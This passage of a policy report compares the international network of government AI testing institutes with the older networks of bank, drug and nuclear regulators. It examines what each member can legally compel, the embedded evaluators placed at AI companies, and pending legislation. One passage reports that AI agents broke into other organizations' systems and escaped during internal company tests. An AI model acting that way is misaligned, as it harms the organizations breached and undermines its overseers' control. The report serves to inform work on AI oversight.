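# How cooperation on frontier AI evaluation differs from established networks of regulators

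## What are AI institutes being compared with, and why?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models or develop methods for testing them. Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The bodies that represent them have different names, but "AI institute" serves as a common term for them all. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. The best-known institutes focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

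Writers on AI policy often compare this network with older groups of national regulators, especially those for banks, medicines and nuclear power. In these regulatory networks, officials from many countries agree on standards or share work, usually without a treaty, and each country then applies the results under its own law. The committee of bank supervisors that meets in Basel has no international powers, yet dozens of countries write the rules it agrees on into law. The comparison suggests that AI institutes might achieve the same for AI. How reliable that forecast is depends on what the AI network does today, how the older networks get their results, and whether the same causes are at work in both.

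### The AI network

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described all three as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to link such bodies. Italy and Germany were potential members at that stage, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Neither was among the ten members that first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

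In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described it as a forum for technical expertise. They planned to work on research, testing, and shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret tests, and to bring in countries at all levels of development. Each of the four plans includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members kept wide discretion over how much they would share.

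The United States was the network's first chair. The founders wanted to avoid duplicated work and a patchwork of national approaches, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), published by NIST, the US standards agency. Bank and drug regulators would have recognized these reasons. At the launch, the members presented findings from a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

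After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the network's name, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the UK government attributed the name change to evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology. Two of the largest members had already renamed their own bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute ("the UK institute" in this report) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and its initials were CAISSI by autumn 2026. This report uses "the US center" for the US body under all three names.

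The network's output is modest. Its members have run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same models and compare methods. The UK institute's account of the third, *International joint testing exercise*, lists participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States. In February 2026 the network published a list of points on which its members agreed and questions they had left open. Its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July, when members met in Seoul, as the AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how outside evaluators should run automated tests, but not how to interpret the results. The members plan more guidance, particularly on AI agents.

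The network cannot license or approve a model, block a release, inspect a developer or fine anyone. Most of its members cannot do these things in their own jurisdictions either, because they lack statutory authority, the power granted by legislation to demand documents, inspect, license, fine or forbid a sale. The UK institute, one of the strongest technically, has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The European Union is the clear exception, but its AI Office gets its regulatory powers from the EU's AI Act, not from the network.

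### Three older networks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes minimum standards for banks, for example on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Its 45 members, from 28 jurisdictions, are all central banks or authorities with formal responsibility for supervising banks. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but members undertake to put each standard into domestic rules by an agreed date and to let the Committee review how closely those rules match. The people who attend are supposed to be senior enough to commit their institutions. The process can still take years. The Committee finished the last parts of Basel III, its package of rules after the 2008 financial crisis, in 2017. In March 2026 about 75% of member jurisdictions had put them into effect or were about to, according to the BIS in *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome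 progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

For medicines, the main body is the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH). It produces guidelines on the evidence that a company must give regulators about a drug's quality, safety and efficacy. Its members include industry associations as well as regulators, unlike in Basel. It had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) by Swissmedic, the Swiss drug regulator. The member regulators must implement what the ICH adopts, according to ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineering. For example, the regulatory members adopted M14, a guideline on using real-world data to study the safety of medicines, on 4 September 2025, and it then passed to national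 and regional authorities to implement, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. A survey commissioned by the ICH found that newer members and observers had increased their use of its guidelines since 2019, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

Drug regulators also cooperate on inspections, partly through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, one of six international bodies that *Harmonizing health* (2025) examines. Inspectorates in the scheme work from a common guide to good manufacturing practice. A regulator that trusts a foreign inspectorate can then use that inspectorate's report on a factory instead of sending its own team. The national authority that receives the report, not the scheme, decides whether to close a factory or recall a drug.

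Nuclear safety regulators cooperate through several overlapping arrangements rather than a single counterpart to the Basel Committee. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that governments may write into national rules. When a government invites it, the agency also sends a team of foreign regulators to review that country's own regulator. Members of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association agree on safety levels for reactors and undertake to adopt them at home. There is also a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which obliges its parties to maintain a regulator with adequate authority, run a licensing system and submit regular reports for the other parties to question. The treaty provides no penalties, and only the national regulator can license a plant or shut one down. All of this is separate from the IAEA's better-known safeguards,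 which are inspections under binding agreements to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" often mean something like these safeguards, which are very different from cooperation among safety regulators.

In all three fields, the international body supplies a text, a review or a report, and a national authority with legal powers gives it practical effect.

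### Why people reach for these precedents

AI institutes are compared with networks of regulators partly because the two seem to face the same problem. Companies sell one product in many countries, each government has authority only over its own territory, and separate checks take up everyone's time. A regulatory network deals with this without years of treaty negotiation, and it gives reformers an existing example to cite. A Microsoft book on global AI governance has separate chapters on the IAEA, on the Basel Committee and related financial bodies, and on civil aviation, particle physics and climate science. *International AI Institutions*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews proposals to adapt existing bodies, such as creating an AI committee for the G20 or changing UNESCO's mandate.

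*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation among the AI institutes. The institutes would run the first evaluations of frontier models and develop their network. Governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits, and the agency would then start to monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centers. Belfield draws on the nuclear model because training a frontier model takes scarce chips and large, visible buildings. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train such models with far less concentrated computing power.

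*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. No group is devoted to cooperation among national safety regulators. The closest work is Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information.

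Hatz's central finding is that writers use the nuclear analogy in several ways that do not require the two fields to be alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others look for warnings, often in the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Still others cite the plans of the 1940s to show that ambitious proposals were once taken seriously. The literature is more skeptical about copying an institution outright. Most works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits: software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the research, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The works on domestic safety regulation are more hopeful, and several recommend adapting the methods of nuclear and aviation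 regulators.

Hatz's defense of the analogy should be discounted somewhat, because the review included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. A critic who thinks the whole comparison is misleading would seldom have qualified. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence that the analogy is sound. The distinction between uses still matters a great deal for regulatory networks. Anyone who expects the AI institutes to develop as the Basel Committee did is using the precedent as a template, which requires the two cases to be alike in the relevant ways.

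### How an argument from precedent works

The full argument is that the Basel Committee brought national bank rules closer together because certain conditions held, and that the AI network can expect a similar result because the same conditions hold for AI testing. People tend to go straight from the Committee's success to the prediction for AI, skipping the claims about conditions, which is where the argument can fail. The precedent is a guide only to the extent that AI testing shares those conditions.

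The causal claim is hard to establish because each network has only one history, and nobody can rerun it with a condition removed. Hatz reports that researchers who study the nuclear case have the same worry. Looking at three networks instead of one helps only somewhat, since people remember these three partly because they lasted. Groups that met for a few years and then dissolved are rarely cited as precedents.

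The AI network could still succeed if a condition is missing. A legislature can grant a power that an institute lacks today, and a network with a smaller aim may not need every condition. Ten institutes can agree on how to run a test, for example, without being able to force a company to submit to one. The comparison should therefore consider how far each condition is missing and whether time or legislation could supply it.

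Five conditions seem to do most of the work in the older networks:

1. Legal power. Members can turn an agreed text into a binding rule at home. Without this, a Basel standard would be a well-informed opinion.

2. Something to exchange. Each member holds information or finished work that the others want, such as an inspection report, and the law allows it to hand this over.

3. A stable object. The drug, the factory or the reactor changes slowly enough that one country's judgment of it still applies when another country comes to rely on it.

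4. An agreed measure. Different testers who examine the same thing get the same result (reproducibility), and the result supports the conclusion that officials draw from it (validity). Bank supervisors argue about how to calculate a capital ratio, but they can at least argue about the same number.

5. Compatible national interests. Members gain more from a common standard than from going their own way or keeping what they know to themselves. Under the Basel Charter, members undertake to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". The US center's parent agency took a different tone in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), promising that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the AI network. Bank supervisors surely fight for national interests too, whatever their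 charter asks of them, so the difference in wording proves little until one looks at what each country stands to lose by cooperating.

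## What can a regulator compel that an AI institute cannot?

Legal power, the first of the five conditions, is the easiest to check because legislatures write it down. Most of the examples below from older fields are American. Most of the companies that build frontier models are American too, so what a regulator can compel and what an AI institute has to ask for can be compared within one country.

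### A drug, a reactor and a bank

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Before testing the drug on people, a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to stop the trial. The FDA must refuse any application that lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Section 704 lets FDA inspectors enter drug factories. An owner who turns them away commits an offense, and the law then treats the factory's drugs as adulterated, so nobody may sell them. Penalties range from seizure of the goods to prison. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 generic drugs from two Indian factories owned by Ranbaxy. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges as part of a $500 million settlement.

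Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibits anyone from possessing or using a reactor without a federal license, now issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC stations its own inspectors at operating plants. Its rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The commission can fine an operator for each day of a violation and can suspend or revoke its license. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years.

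A national bank needs a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, before it can open. The National Bank Act lets the agency's examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Under section 8 of the same act, supervisors can order a bank to stop a practice, remove its executives, fine it or end its deposit insurance. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination faces up to five years in prison. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve responded to years of customer abuses at Wells Fargo by barring the bank from growing until it improved its management. The limit stayed in place for more than seven years.

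In all three cases the company needs the government to act before it may begin. If the FDA does nothing, the drug stays off the market. In the United States, however, a developer may release an AI model unless somebody finds a legal reason to stop it. A slow or short-staffed drug regulator holds up companies, which gives them a reason to want it better funded. AI developers don't have that reason, because a slow AI institute doesn't delay their releases.

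Regulators seldom use their strongest powers. Bank examiners settle most problems by writing privately to management, and management usually complies. This can resemble the polite cooperation between AI institutes and developers. But a bank knows that if it refuses, the examiner can force it to comply, which an AI institute cannot do to a developer.

### How an agreed text becomes a rule

In December 2010 the Basel Committee published the main text of Basel III, which no bank was required to follow at the time. One of its standards sets a bank's minimum high-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, at 4.5% of its assets after weighting them by risk.

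American supervisors could make the Committee's 4.5% minimum binding because Congress had already given them the power to do so. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 directs them to set minimum capital levels for banks and lets them treat a shortfall as an unsafe practice. In 2013 the three federal banking agencies used their powers to issue a domestic rule containing the 4.5% minimum. A bank that falls below it now faces restrictions under American law, as well as orders that a court can enforce. The European Union put the same minimum into a regulation of its own.

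The FDA publishes texts from the ICH, the international council for drug standards, as guidance. Under the agency's own rules, guidance binds neither companies nor the FDA, and a company may depart from it if it can satisfy the statute in another way. Few companies want to take that risk, because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The FDA's control over approval therefore gives force to guidelines that are formally optional.

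Neither route is open to most members of the AI network. If the ten members agreed on a test for every frontier model, the UK institute could run it on any model that a company supplied. It could not order a company to supply a model, to wait for the result or to fix what the test uncovered. The agreement would bind at most the institutes' own conduct. It might still influence companies, since a developer that ignored a test endorsed by ten governments would have to explain itself to customers and insurers. This pressure works best on companies that already care about their reputation for safety, which are probably not the ones that most need it.

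### The United States: access by invitation

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told several departments to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency assigns that label, mainly based on the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

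That clause has a limited legal effect. It stops officials from treating the voluntary framework as a de facto license, but it does not stop Congress from passing a licensing statute, and a president would struggle to create a licensing system for AI models without one. The CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the government gains no authority to delay or prevent a release. If officials find something alarming on day 29, they can warn the developer and look for another law that applies.

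The administration completed the framework in August and gave the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people who attended the briefings, reported that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single agency is accountable for it. A drug company, by contrast, can read the law that governs its application and sue if the FDA misapplies it.

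The US center's access to models also depends on the developers' consent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In late September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitments are "morally binding" in that a company that breaks them breaks a promise, but the pledge itself imposes no penalty.

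In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now also acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

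Critics of the move fear that political appointees will alter or mute findings that industry dislikes. Supporters argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The White House gave a more practical reason in October, when The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials there. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), an official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. All of this could be true, and even an independent center is not much use if nobody in power listens to it. But the halt in publishing makes the critics' fear hard to rule out, because outsiders can no longer compare what the center found with what the government did.

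A statute would help with this, but only to a limited extent. The Atomic Energy Act's successor legislation gives NRC commissioners fixed terms and lists the grounds on which a president may remove them, yet President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of those grounds. The FDA has never had such independence, since it sits inside a cabinet department and the president chooses its head. But it does have legal duties. An FDA commissioner who stopped reviewing drug applications would be breaking the law, and companies waiting for approval could sue. The US center has no such duty to keep publishing.

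### The United Kingdom: strong testers without a statute

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up by administrative decision, so no Act of Parliament defines its duties, and ministers can rename it or change its priorities without a vote. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, the Labour government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. In 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that the institute still depended on companies' goodwill.

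Lord Holmes, a Conservative backbench peer, reintroduced the best-known AI bill in Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in March 2025. It proposed an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Backbench bills rarely pass without government support, and this one would not have given the UK institute the power to demand models.

Some British regulators can compel AI companies in other ways. The Information Commissioner can demand documents about the use of personal data and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has similar powers over online services covered by the Online Safety Act. Neither has a general power to obtain an unreleased model and test it for the sort of capabilities the institute looks for, such as whether it can help someone attack a power grid.

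A reasonable argument for leaving the institute as it is is that companies may show an adviser things they would hide from an enforcer. A legal right of access could also lead them to communicate through lawyers instead of engineers. Bank supervision gives some reason to doubt this. Examiners have far-reaching powers, and banks still talk to them constantly, partly because the law keeps what they say confidential. The European Union is now finding out how candid AI companies remain when they can be compelled to share information.

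### The European Union: a member with real powers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Drug law has a similar reach. The FDA could act against factories in India because their owner wanted American customers. The European Commission's AI Office has supervised general-purpose model companies under the Act since August 2025, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

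Before that date, European officials were in much the same position as the British. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined an invitation, reportedly sent at short notice, to discuss the cyber risks of its Claude Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency. A Commission spokesman said that once its powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, a threat no other member of the AI network could have made as credibly.

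The powers form a ladder, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

1. Information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can require a company to hand over documents. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

2. Evaluation. If the information is insufficient, or the office's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

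3. Measures. Under Article 93 the office can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Fines support all three. They can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* applies that ceiling to refusing information or access as well as to breaking the main rules. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for such refusals, but the article's text does not include it. He estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

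The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), show how far a compelled evaluation could go. The Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the systems that host it, with up to the same access as the company's own employees. It can make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers did. It can also keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if the case is urgent and it has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

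These are regulatory powers, but they do not include the power to license models. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is building one of the most advanced models. It can then put the model on sale without waiting for approval. The AI Office is therefore more like a bank supervisor, which watches firms already in business, than a drug regulator.

The EU's AI Office has taken the first step in its enforcement process. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs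 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a company ignored the first letter, the Commission would send a further request before imposing a fine, according to Euractiv.

In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's requests. The requests to the two companies followed incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The office had already judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen's description closely matches the August letters, so she may have been describing the same round of requests rather than a second one. Either way, this is the clearest example so far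 of what legal power adds, because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can only ask again when a company discloses too little.

The Act may not cover these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, while these agents escaped during companies' internal tests. If the companies successfully argue that the Act does not cover such tests, the office will lose authority over much of the activity that now seems riskiest.

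None of the press reports from the autumn describes a compelled evaluation, a fine or a withdrawal. The Commission would not necessarily see that as a failure, because its guidance on the August change calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 for this work by 2030.

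The EU could also give the AI network's guidance legal weight, which it otherwise lacks. Article 55 of the Act requires companies with the riskiest models to evaluate them using protocols that reflect "the state of the art". If the AI Office treated the network's *Best Practice* guidance as evidence of the state of the art, the guidance would matter in law without being binding, much as ICH guidelines do at the FDA. This would be a small version of the Basel mechanism, operating through one member. Companies and the other nine governments would then have a reason to argue much harder over the wording.

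### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada

South Korea comes closest to the European model. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected violations, demand documents and order a company to correct or stop a violation. Such an order matters far more than a fine to a company that spends billions on training. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

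The Korean act also gives the country's AI safety institute a basis in legislation, which the American and British bodies lack. But the power to investigate belongs to the ministry, and the institute supplies research and expertise. This arrangement is reasonable, since a regulator can use another body's laboratory, but it means that a Korean official at a meeting of the AI network may come from the institute, which tests models, and not from the ministry, which could enforce an agreement. The Basel Committee avoids this problem by admitting only central banks and authorities responsible for bank supervision.

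Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines. Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks and testing tools instead of a general AI law, and its designated AI safety institute is a research center at a university.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister demand records, order audits and halt the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament. Canada had opened its AI safety institute only two months earlier, and the institute continued as a research program with no comparable law in force. Institutes do not necessarily acquire powers as they mature, because a legislature has to vote to grant them. The delay after lawmakers agree on a text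 need not be long, since the EU took a little over two years to get from the final text of its AI Act to working enforcement powers.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Some companies have offered a private substitute for compulsory inspection. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared the METR employees to resident bank examiners, officials who work full-time inside the largest banks.

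The comparison is fair as a description of daily work, since both groups sit among the firm's staff, follow its work continuously and can learn things that no outsider would think to ask about. Whether it holds beyond that depends on what happens when the evaluator and the firm disagree.

A bank cannot refuse its examiners or make them leave, whereas no American statute obliges Anthropic to keep METR, an evaluator it invited. Banks must also pay fees for their own supervision and cannot withhold them from an examiner they dislike. An invited evaluator has to find money elsewhere or depend on the goodwill of the industry it examines.

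Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require what it describes as narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the company made the decision itself, and readers have to take the central estimate largely on trust.

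Bank examinations are even more secret, but the agency controls disclosure instead of the bank. The examination report belongs to the agency, and the bank may not publish it. The public therefore learns more from METR about Anthropic than it usually learns from examiners about a bank. Examiners do not need publicity, because their agency can order the bank to change. METR can do little except publish, so every redaction weakens its main source of influence.

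The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with independent testing, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) a month before Anthropic's announcement. The letter, signed by more than 100 people, asks for full editorial control, several evaluators with different expertise, redactions limited in time and purpose, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Many signatories, including one at METR, lead or work for evaluation organizations, so they know the practice but also have a stake in it. Anthropic's terms appear to meet the condition on access and partly meet the one on editorial control. The letter also calls for codifying and enforcing such conditions, which no company can do for the whole industry.

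In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Both programs give outsiders a better view than most governments have today. The EU's procedural rules describe equally deep access, which the Commission can demand by legal decision. If the Commission ever does this, its role will be much closer to a bank examiner's than METR's is.

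### What American legislation would add

Several proposals in Congress would change the US center or the rules for developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes two efforts led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers a bill and a set of principles from the Senate. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports on a bill by the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner.

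| Proposal | Stage reached | What it would create |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte bill on the US center | House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 | A legal footing, a new name and authorized funding for the center |
| Young–Cantwell bill (S 3952) | Introduced in the Senate | A legal footing for the center, with a duty to develop voluntary testing standards |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Bipartisan draft | A legal footing for the center and provisions on frontier model safety, while overriding many state AI laws |
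| Cantwell principles | Outline without bill text, October 2026 | Federal standards, continuous testing by government and outside groups, independent audits and incident reports |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Introduced in September 2026 | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day |

The two bills that concern only the center would make it harder to abolish or neglect, but they would do little about a developer that refuses a test. The Cantwell principles would go much further by making testing and audits mandatory, though an aide told Roll Call that the penalties were still undecided. The Schatz–Warner bill specifies a fine of $250,000 a day, or about $91 million for a single violation that lasts a year, which is enough to matter to a large developer without threatening its survival.

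States have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a generally pro-market think tank. The report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

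California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It places a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. An earlier version of the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped that ban.

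California and New York can therefore punish a developer for failing to disclose required information or for breaking its own published commitments, but neither can require it to get approval before release. The US center, which represents the country in the AI network, does not gain these states' powers. In California, for example, developers send incident reports to a state emergency agency, and the center has no automatic right to see them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would override many state AI laws, so its effect on compulsory powers depends on whether Congress replaces the powers it removes.

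## What does each member have to share, and may it share it?

Regulators exchange information because each has information the others lack. In 2012, ultrasonic tests revealed thousands of possible flaws in the steel vessel of Doel 3, a Belgian nuclear reactor. Several other countries had reactors with vessels from the same Dutch manufacturer, so the Belgian regulator invited their regulators to discuss the finding. They got an early warning, and Belgium got help from foreign specialists. Belgium would also want to hear from them if the next flaw turned up in one of their reactors, as it might. Because each regulator has a selfish reason to take part, this kind of cooperation tends to last longer than cooperation based on goodwill.

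Such an exchange works only if each side has information the other wants and is legally allowed to share it, and AI institutes have trouble with both conditions.

### One factory inspection instead of two

The United States and the European Union each want to know whether factories in the other's territory make medicines properly. They agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's inspections but never fully implemented the agreement, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), in the Official Journal of the European Union, contains the current rules.

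Suppose a factory in Ireland makes tablets for American patients and the Irish regulator has just inspected it. If the FDA asks for the report, the Irish regulator has 30 days to send it. The FDA relies on the facts in the report, such as a missing batch record, but decides for itself what to do about them under American law. If it has doubts, it can ask the Irish regulator to inspect the factory again, and that regulator has 15 days to say whether it will. The FDA may also send its own team, though the agreement treats this as an exception. The two regulators also warn each other about recalls and counterfeits.

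The agreement also saves companies work. Since July 2019, EU importers have not had to repeat quality tests on each batch of human medicine from the United States if the manufacturer has already done them there.

The FDA used European reports in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The number reached a record 198 in 2024, according to *FDA*, a summary from GMP Publishing. It fell to 61 in 2025, when the FDA carried out 1,248 inspections itself, according to the agency's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The FDA therefore avoids a useful but modest number of inspections, and that number varies a lot from year to year. The main benefit may be that inspectors who don't have to visit Ireland or Spain can go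 to India and China, where the FDA has no such agreement.

Reports from regulators outside the agreement are less useful. FDA staff have to judge each one separately, and they told the GAO that one report was three pages long and had too little detail to use. Differences in law limit sharing even within the agreement. The FDA regulates sunscreen as a drug, for example, while European regulators treat it as a cosmetic and so may have no suitable report to send.

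Building enough trust for this system took years. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, by the FDA official Abdoo (2019), describes how the FDA sent staff from 2014 to watch European officials audit all 28 national inspectorates. Each inspectorate also had to supply four of its inspection reports, its inspectors' training records and a list of the factories it oversaw. The FDA finished the assessments for human medicines in July 2019. By that December it had put off 157 inspections in the EU, and the two sides had carried out 43 inspections at each other's request. Abdoo adds that a National Academies committee had found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work, so the case for them rests more on counts of avoided inspections than on evidence about patients' health.

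### How a drug regulator may pass on a company's secrets

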